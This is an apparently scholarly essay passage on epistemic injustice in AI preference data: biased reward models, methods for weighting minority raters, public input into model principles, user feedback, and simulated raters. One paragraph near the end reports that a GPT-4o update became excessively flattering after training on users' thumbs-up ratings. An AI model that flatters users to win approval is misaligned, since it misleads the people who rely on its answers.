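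AI-EDI-Space looks far more equal, but the model was right only about half the time, and a model that represents everyone badly can still get an excellent equality score. On Jester, a technique called Mehestan scaling, which adjusts each person's scores based on everyone else's, lowered the Gini coefficient but more than tripled the average error. The gap between the best- and worst-represented people also nearly tripled, so fairness improved by one measure and worsened by the other. Rescaling may have changed the size of the errors, which makes the averages hard to compare.

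Gowaikar and colleagues go too far in taking wide variation between users as a sign of possible epistemic injustice. A model may predict someone's choices badly only because she is outvoted, and the calculation doesn't include anyone's race, gender or disability. The Gini coefficient would be the same whether the people who were always outvoted were Muslims or people who prefer short answers. Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, give a stricter standard, close to Fricker's. They count credibility deficits as epistemic injustice when they are systematic and structured by identity-based prejudice. To apply this standard to raters, a developer would need to know how reliable the raters are and which social groups they belong to, as well as the model's errors.

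Many developers and researchers can't do the calculation because many of the best-known public preference datasets don't record which rater made which choice. Gowaikar and colleagues list five that don't, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons and Safe RLHF. They ask researchers to publish anonymous rater identifiers. With these, others could check whether the same raters are repeatedly overruled, but not whether those raters have anything in common.

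### What reward models do with African American Language

Researchers who don't know who the raters were can still test the reward models trained on the raters' choices. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test in which each question comes with a better and a worse answer. They used a rule-based program to translate the questions and answers from White Mainstream English, their term for standard American English, into African American Language (AAL). Then they checked whether the models still gave the better answer a higher score.

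All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL versions, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. Some of the mistakes could matter to users. On a question about interpreting blood test results, one model correctly favoured a cautious answer that recommended seeing a doctor, but after translation it favoured one that cheerfully offered to review the results.

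The models also gave translated answers lower scores than the originals. But the rules may have produced unnatural sentences, which a reward model could mark down for reasons unrelated to dialect. Mire and colleagues therefore also tested 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, mostly from social media. Six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. This test was also imperfect, because the texts had no questions attached and looked little like a chatbot's answers.

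When a question was in African American Language (AAL), every model gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English. Some AAL speakers might want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less desirable and less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A developer would have to ask AAL speakers which kind of answer they want in different situations.

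The clearest finding is that the models judge answers less accurately when people write in AAL. This has little to do with taste, because the researchers assumed that translation didn't change which answer was better. The finding doesn't show that anyone outvoted or disbelieved AAL speakers during rating. Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the preference datasets, which may partly explain the drop in accuracy. If so, AAL speakers lost out because of what the comparisons contained, and counting the raters' choices more fairly wouldn't have helped them much.

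### Choosing whose judgments count

In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, a way to classify online comments without a simple majority vote. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label any comment. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, for example 12 people of whom six speak African American Language (AAL). The system picks raters who fit, predicts their labels and takes the median, repeating this with many such juries to get a stable answer. When content moderators designed their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed.

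Jury learning makes the developer decide openly whose judgment matters for a question. A developer who uses majority labels makes the same decision by choosing a pool of raters, but may never notice. For the friendly messages in AAL, a jury of AAL speakers would be far more accurate than the general pool. But whoever chooses the jury could pick one that gives the verdict they want. The jurors' votes are also predictions, and will be poor when a rater has labelled few similar comments, because her demographic group is a weak predictor of her individual judgments. Unlike a real juror, a predicted one can't explain the greeting to the others.

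Other methods, such as *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), protect whichever group does worst. The paper proves that a single reward model can't match every group when one has sufficiently distinctive preferences. Its lower limit on the mismatch rises as a group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the pool shrinks. In an experiment with film reviews, most of the feedback favoured positive reviews and a minority favoured short ones. A model trained on the pooled feedback wrote positive reviews but ignored the minority's preference for brevity.

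Their alternative groups raters into clusters by their choices and fits a reward model to each cluster. It then trains the language model to maximize the average score of the lowest-scoring cluster, which is why such methods are called max-min. In the college example, if answer B counts as zero for everyone, answer A scores −5 for the poorer students, so max-min training would choose B.

Max-min training would also choose B if the poorer students made up only 1 per cent of the pool and lost just 0.1. The other 99 per cent would each give up a benefit of 1 to spare them that loss. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) gives a general formula for the loss in average benefit. Suppose one policy gives most people an amount d more than another policy, but gives a minority with share s of the population d less. Choosing the policy that protects the minority lowers the average by (1 − 2s) × d,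 which is 0.9d for a minority of 5 per cent. Max-min training also needs a common scale on which to compare groups, so a cluster that uses words like "terrible" freely, or contains people who hate mixed-race couples, could control the result.

In group-robust training, which Ramesh and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer tells the algorithm which group each comparison came from, and the algorithm concentrates on the group whose choices the model predicts worst. This can stop a small group's choices from being outweighed by the majority's. But it works badly if a group's choices are hard to predict for other reasons. If raters click at random, the model will always predict their choices badly, and the algorithm will keep giving them weight although there is nothing to learn from them.

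### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also record how much raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each output a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between the outputs explained 89 per cent of the variation in estimated scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined. The method had detected that raters were applying different standards without being given that information. It doesn't need rater identifiers, but it can't show who disagrees or whether they are right.

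Slocum and colleagues preserve disagreement in the system's answers by splitting the usual penalty into two parts, one that keeps the system close to its starting point and one that rewards variety. With the right setting and a neutral starting point, an answer that 80 per cent of raters prefer appears 80 per cent of the time instead of almost always. In their experiments, variety increased, but quality fell when they pushed the setting too far, perhaps because some of the preserved disagreement was only error.

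Proportional answers suit questions of taste, such as what to cook tonight, where a minority's favourite deserves to appear sometimes. They work less well when someone needs a particular answer. In the college example, each poorer student would have a 49 per cent chance of hearing about the grant. A chatbot also should not recommend a dangerous dose of medicine to one user in five because one rater in five approved of it.

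A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different answers to different groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that works for many groups at once, even if they overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees and compared what each group received with the best single recipe for that group, which could be one coffee or a random mixture. On average, the worst-served group got about 78 per cent of the benefit of its best recipe under a method that ignored groups, and about 93 per cent under the new method.

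For the college chatbot, this would mean giving A to richer students and B to poorer ones, which is better for both groups than giving everyone the same answer. However, the developer has to list the groups in advance, and any group left off the list gets no guarantee of its own. The developer also has to know who belongs to each group, both in training and whenever someone uses the system, and a student may not want to tell a company how much her parents earn.

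Separate answers also help only if the person who receives the answer is the one it affects. Hearing parents who ask about their deaf baby belong to the hearing group, so the system would give them the answer that hearing people prefer. The baby will live with the consequences, and deaf adults, who know what it is like to grow up deaf, would have no influence on the advice.

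## What the proposed repairs fix, and the wrongs they risk

If the developer asked Deaf adults what advice hearing parents should receive, they could influence that advice. Jury learning and group-robust training change how much a rater's answer counts, but other proposed repairs change how developers ask for people's views. Developers can ask raters for their reasons, let them talk to one another, invite communities to draft the principles, or collect corrections from users. A repair may address testimonial injustice but not hermeneutical injustice, or the reverse.

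### New raters, old guidelines

Suppose a developer has never hired disabled raters because a manager assumes they take offence too easily. Its form lets raters flag only an insult, a threat or a false statement in a chatbot's answer. A new manager rejects the assumption, hires 20 disabled raters and trusts their labels as much as anyone's, which ends the testimonial injustice. The new raters flag a slang insult about people with cerebral palsy that the earlier raters had missed.

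The same raters then see an answer to a woman who uses a wheelchair and is planning a day out with her brother. The chatbot addresses its advice to the brother, telling him to choose a café she will like and to check that she isn't getting tired. Many disabled people know this habit of talking to a companion instead of to them, and the BBC named a radio programme about disability after it, *Does He Take Sugar?* But the answer contains no insult, threat or false statement, so all 20 raters leave the boxes empty. The developer believes them again and concludes that disabled people see nothing wrong with the answer.

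The hermeneutical injustice remains because disabled people had no say in what the boxes would be. Hiring 200 more disabled raters would only make the developer more confident in its mistake. The developer needs to add a new box or give raters some other way to object. Even a new box wouldn't be enough if disabled raters ticked it and the developer dismissed them as oversensitive.

Real guidelines are usually broader than this form, but developers still choose the criteria, and a more diverse pool of raters doesn't change that. *Desired behaviors* quotes Anthropic researchers who picked "helpful, honest, and harmless" partly because the words are "simple and memorable" and seem to cover most of what "we" want from an AI system. The paper calls this justification circular.

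### Written reasons

If the form had included a text box, the 20 raters could have written that the chatbot ignored the woman who asked. Written reasons help most with hermeneutical dissent, where people have a concept that the guidelines lack. Reasons can also keep developers from wrongly dismissing raters as careless. Munir and colleagues describe methods that use raters' justifications to distinguish genuine consensus from low-effort answers. When a rater explains what a slur means, the developer has evidence of her attention that a competence score can't provide.

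A rater's written reasons are weaker evidence of attention now that a chatbot can write them. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of crowd-workers on a summarising task had used a language model.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI to collect reasons on a large scale. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts on contested matters. For each prompt they ranked four answers, then rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

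Language models then removed criteria that ignored the instructions, had little to do with the prompt, or seemed unclear or "excessively subjective". The researchers published the roughly 15,000 remaining criteria as one dataset. They also used a language model and human reviewers to condense these into a second dataset, with up to four compatible criteria for each prompt.

Filtering criteria for clarity and condensing them can both lose what a marginalised person is trying to say. Someone who has no shared concept for her experience is likely to describe it vaguely, so a filter for clarity may remove her criterion. The unpaid carers who disliked being called selfless might have written only "it feels wrong to praise her". Condensing can lose even clear criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for the Islamic context that explains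 why people there accept the practice. The condensed list includes gender equality and simple analogies, but not Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

The larger dataset gives unusual criteria more influence. When an answer meets a criterion, it gains or loses

mean rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

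before the researchers rescale the total. Suppose 16 people rate a ready-made criterion and give it an average of 6. It is worth 6 × 2, or 12 points. A criterion that one woman wrote and rated 10 is worth 10 points, although she was the only person to rate it. The rule would give a lone bigot's criterion just as much weight.

In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The higher-scoring answer won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, so the criteria capture some of what people want, but far from all of it. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare existing GPT-5 models and did not report training a model on them. Their project makes disagreement visible, but it is not yet evidence that written reasons make a chatbot treat anyone better.

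### Deliberation among raters

Raters can also label an item alone, discuss it, and then label it again. When five raters judge a message between teenagers and only two know the slang, those two can explain it to the others before anyone counts the answers. For *Cicero* (2019), Quanze Chen and colleagues had crowd-workers argue about their answers in live text discussions. On a word-game task with right answers, accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent. But the experiment didn't involve training a chatbot, and there may be no right answer about which of two condolence messages is kinder.

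Discussion is also the most promising remedy when nobody has the concept, as with the unpaid carers. Asking them for written reasons would help less, because a carer who doesn't understand her own reaction has little to write.

People can commit testimonial injustice in a discussion as easily as in court. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) found that women in experimental discussion groups had substantially less voice and authority than men. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority. A lone deaf rater in a group of hearing people might give in without being persuaded. If the developer keeps the labels from before the discussion, it can at least see that she changed her answer and ask her privately why.

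Who should be in the discussion depends on the injustice. People who share an experience may find it easier to develop a concept for it among themselves, while people who already have a concept need to explain it to others who don't.

### Principles drafted by communities and the public

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held discussions to find out what rules chatbots should follow. The Google DeepMind team recruited 44 people from four groups in the United States: 12 women, nine Latino people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Each group had two 90-minute online sessions with a professional moderator, and different people attended each session.

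The researchers consulted experts on hateful speech against each group, then used a language model to generate conversations on the themes the experts suggested. They chose ambiguous examples, such as ones that might imply a Latino person was in the country illegally. Participants rated the examples and wrote their reasons before the discussion. The researchers then turned the discussions into rules, had experts on the communities review them, and compared them with three sets of rules written by AI developers.

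This procedure addresses hermeneutical marginalisation directly, because people from marginalised groups helped make the rules. But the researchers and experts had already chosen harmful speech as the subject, and the researchers turned the participants' views into rules. Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025), in *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, warn that such translation can devalue a community's own concepts, and argue that researchers should start from its vocabulary. Bergman and colleagues concluded that discussion brought out views that people in different social positions hold but don't usually state. Their project produced a document but didn't train a new model, so it can't show what the rules would do in practice.

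Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Their team, from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The team couldn't match them by race because the survey company's tools didn't record it. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements about how an AI system should behave.

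Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. They tried to rewrite statements before deleting them. For example, "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." If Carmita Wood had written a statement in 1974, she would not have had the term "sexually harass", and a moderator might have found her attempt too vague to keep.

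An algorithm then divided the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and the researchers kept those that scored at least about 0.72. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 70 per cent in the other scores 0.67 and fails, while one with 86 per cent in both scores 0.74 and passes.

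*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects people who form one of the two voting groups, but not a smaller minority spread across both. Suppose disabled people make up 3 per cent of each group. If they all reject a statement that 90 per cent of everyone else accepts, it has 87 per cent support in each group and scores 0.76, so it passes. If they all accept a statement that 60 per cent of everyone else accepts, it scores 0.37 and fails.

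Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own. The public model showed less bias on a test covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively rather than refuse.

This is the best evidence that public input can change a trained model, but it doesn't show that the model followed any particular group's principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its principles. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) described the same gap in research on such models.

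OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a similar exercise for the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. It analyses the study of about 1,000 people that later supplied the criteria for *CoVal*. Participants had to read English but could write their reasons in their native language. Researchers had a model apply the Spec, which participants had not read, to rank the answers participants had judged. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The differences were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

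The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the Spec represents minorities. A group making up 5 per cent of participants could agree with the model only 20 per cent of the time, and the average would still be 80 per cent if everyone else agreed 83 per cent of the time. OpenAI also concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the document.

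OpenAI used two methods to propose changes. In one, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, suggested new wording and tested whether it improved agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the changes against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed that participants would want the system to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

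OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some and rejecting or deferring others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants widely shared, so the method was not designed to find a concept that only a minority uses. OpenAI also never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. Such a check would be feasible, since OpenAI had already run pilots in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules.

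These changes to the text of the Model Spec may affect later models, because OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluation, but the 2025 project didn't measure any such effect. Other researchers have used community methods in testing. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), for example, combines data from communities with expert opinion to decide how to judge health chatbots. Such testing can reveal a fault that developers had no category for, but someone still has to correct it.

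### Feedback from marginalised users

Most people will never work as raters or join a focus group, but many use chatbots and notice when an answer misrepresents them. In the bachelor's thesis *Incorporating User Feedback into Post-Training LLM Improvement to Promote Hermeneutical Justice*, Turgut (2025) designed a prototype form to help them explain what is wrong. Users select a passage, answer questions about how it compares with their own experience, choose a type of inaccuracy, and then rewrite the passage or provide a better source.

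Eight people with ADHD tried this form and a standard one modelled on those in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All eight found the new form easier to use for correcting inaccurate terms, seven for correcting stereotypes, and six for showing the variety of people's experiences. Their comments on the new form were also more specific. On the standard form they might say only that an answer was stereotypical, but on the new one they wrote an alternative.

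Developers can also use a rewritten passage to train a reward model on what was wrong with the original. Suppose a user deletes only the apology from the earlier example of a long letter apologising for asking a landlord for a ramp. The developer can pair her version with the original and mark hers as better. The two letters are nearly the same length, so the difference in their scores comes almost entirely from the missing apology. In the raters' original choices, the effect of the apology couldn't be separated from the effect of length.

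The form works best for users who already know what the answer should say. Some participants were unsure of the correct answer, and one wanted a box for general comments. Turgut acknowledges that the form should allow more uncertainty. Wood could have marked the word "flirting" as wrong, but she would have had nothing to put in its place. The study was also very small, used some deliberately inaccurate answers, and did not train a model on the feedback.

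Feedback from ordinary use can change a trained model, though not always for the better. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it excessively flattering. The company said that a new reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Those ratings came from users in general, whereas Turgut suggests giving more weight to feedback from under-represented groups. To do that, the developer would have to identify their members and exclude people who pretend to belong.

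### Who has to do the explaining

All four repairs require marginalised people to explain themselves. In *Epistemic Exploitation* (2016), the philosopher Nora Berenstain describes how privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about oppression. The work is often unpaid, unrecognised and emotionally draining, and listeners may respond with doubt. If someone refuses to explain, others may blame her for their ignorance.

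Suppose a developer asks for a written reason only when a rater disagrees with the majority. In the earlier example of advice about deaf babies, each deaf rater disagreed on nine of ten pairs and each hearing rater on one. If a reason takes five minutes to write, a deaf rater spends 45 minutes writing reasons and a hearing rater spends five. If a filter then deletes the deaf rater's reasons as too subjective, her extra work has no effect.

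Developers can ask people for their reasons without exploiting them by paying for their time, asking everyone, and letting people decline without losing work. Bergman and colleagues paid their participants $75 an hour. Developers can also read what deaf people have already published before asking anyone to explain it again. Never asking would spare people the work, but it would also deny them a chance to influence the system.

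Pay doesn't fully answer the objection when people need the money too much to refuse. Turgut's form would rely on people correcting a company's product while they use it. A company that benefits from those corrections has a reason to pay for them, and it could at least tell users what it did with them.

### Treating one person as the voice of her group

A developer could reduce the burden by consulting just one deaf person, but might then treat her as a spokesperson for all deaf people. Emmalon Davis argues in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* (2016) that this is itself a testimonial injustice, because prejudice can wrong a speaker by giving her too much credibility as well as too little. A teacher who asks the only black student in a class for "the black view" is treating her as interchangeable with other black people, even if he trusts her completely. He may also overlook what she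 knows about other subjects, such as chemistry.

Guidelines can wrongly treat one rater as the representative of a community. Coyne gives an example of a question that asks a rater to weigh helpfulness against harmfulness "as a representative of the community". A rater hired through a crowdwork platform has no standing to answer it, because no community chose her to represent it.

Suppose 45 per cent of a group would find an image harmful. One member's yes or no cannot show that share. A random sample of ten would typically be off by about 16 percentage points, and a sample of 100 by about 5. Since a person's demographic group is a weak guide to her labels, a developer that relies on one member will often misjudge the rest.

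A defender of consultation can reply that a developer can consult someone because of her experience without treating her as a spokesperson. The developer can ask "Would this bother you?" instead of "Would this bother deaf people?", recruit enough deaf people to see where they disagree, and consult them about unrelated subjects, such as tax returns, as well as deafness. If it wants someone to speak for a group, it can approach an organisation whose members choose its leaders. But recruiting more people means asking more people to explain themselves, so pay and freedom to refuse become more important.

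### Who gets into the room

Asking more people doesn't help if they all come from the better-off part of a group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. The people who reach a seminar or a boardroom are rarely the worst off, and deferring to them can give them influence that was meant for others. Táíwò calls this elite capture, in which a group's advantaged members take control of benefits intended for the whole group.

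The recruitment rules in these projects make the problem likely. Bergman and colleagues required fluent English and held their sessions by video. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They cited a poll in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so a large minority had not. People without internet access would struggle to join any of these studies, although software may affect their benefits or medical care.

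One reply is that an unrepresentative group can still help people outside it. Lin Farley worked at a university, but the term her group chose, "sexual harassment", has helped waitresses and factory workers who never attended its meetings. A concept that spreads can be more useful to the worst off than a seat on a panel. This depends on the group wanting to solve a problem that others share.

Táíwò proposes spending less effort on deferring to the right people and more on building institutions that get results. His example is Flint, Michigan, where residents worked with scientists to prove that their water was contaminated. They needed clean water more than an audience for their experience. A developer could apply the idea by testing whether its chatbot gives good advice to people who didn't take part, such as prisoners or users who can barely read, and changing it until it does.

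### Disagreement and harmful preferences

Even a well-chosen group will disagree. Ajmani and colleagues argue that everyone has a right to choose the terms for their own experience. In a conversation with one person, a chatbot can easily respect this by following the user's choice between "autistic" and "has autism". This is harder when it writes a leaflet for a school, because either term will displease someone. The developer can record both views and explain its choice, rather than claim that "the autistic community" has decided.

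Some preferences would also harm others. Suppose a panel from a religious minority proposes that a chatbot should never tell gay young people from its community where to find support. The panel members may describe their faith accurately and sincerely. The developer can believe them and still reject the rule, because it would harm gay young people.

This reply could let a developer reject any unwelcome preference by calling it harmful. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, considered whether more permissive rules might allow mass manipulation. That concern is serious, and participants who saw one prompt at a time were poorly placed to judge it, but leaving the judgment to reviewers gives the company the final decision. To guard against abuse, the developer can publish its reasons and apply the same test to the majority's preferences. If it rejects the panel's rule because the rule would cut young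 people off from help, it should also reject a popular rule that would cut off young people from the minority.

A developer should also privately consult people with little power inside the group. A gay teenager, for example, is unlikely to contradict the rest of the panel in front of his parents' friends.

### Simulated raters

If a language model could answer faithfully as a deaf woman or a Dalit man, it would seem to avoid many of these problems, because nobody would have to explain anything and a developer could consult thousands of simulated people overnight. The small model that Rastogi and colleagues tried did not simulate people faithfully.

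In a broader test, *Large Language Models that Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. The models' answers were often closer to what outsiders think of a group than to what its members say about themselves. One likely reason is that online text seldom states who wrote it, so a model that learns what to write after "blind person" learns partly from sighted people. The models' answers also varied less than people's. Changing the prompts reduced these problems but didn't remove them.

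Models predict people's answers more accurately when they have more than a demographic label to work from. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The simulated people matched the participants' answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for instance, the simulations would get 68 per cent right. Simulations that used only demographic information scored about 71 per cent on the same relative measure.

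Both studies used models several generations old, and newer ones may imitate people more faithfully. But the better method required a long interview with every person it imitated, so it could spare those people further questions but could not replace asking them in the first place. A survey answer is also easier to predict than an objection that nobody has put into words.

Munir and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models learn from data that earlier models have approved, leaving no way for new human objections to enter. If a model trained on everything published before 1975 had been asked to answer as a secretary whose boss kept touching her, it might have given a convincing account of a woman who disliked "flirting". But nobody had yet published the term "sexual harassment", which Wood and the other women would choose when they met.

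Simulation is easiest to defend as a supplement. A developer could use it to find answers that might offend a group, then pay members of the group to judge those answers, which would spare them from reading thousands of harmless ones or the worst abuse. The developer should also give them a random sample of the answers that the simulation passed, because those will include the ones with faults it can't detect.
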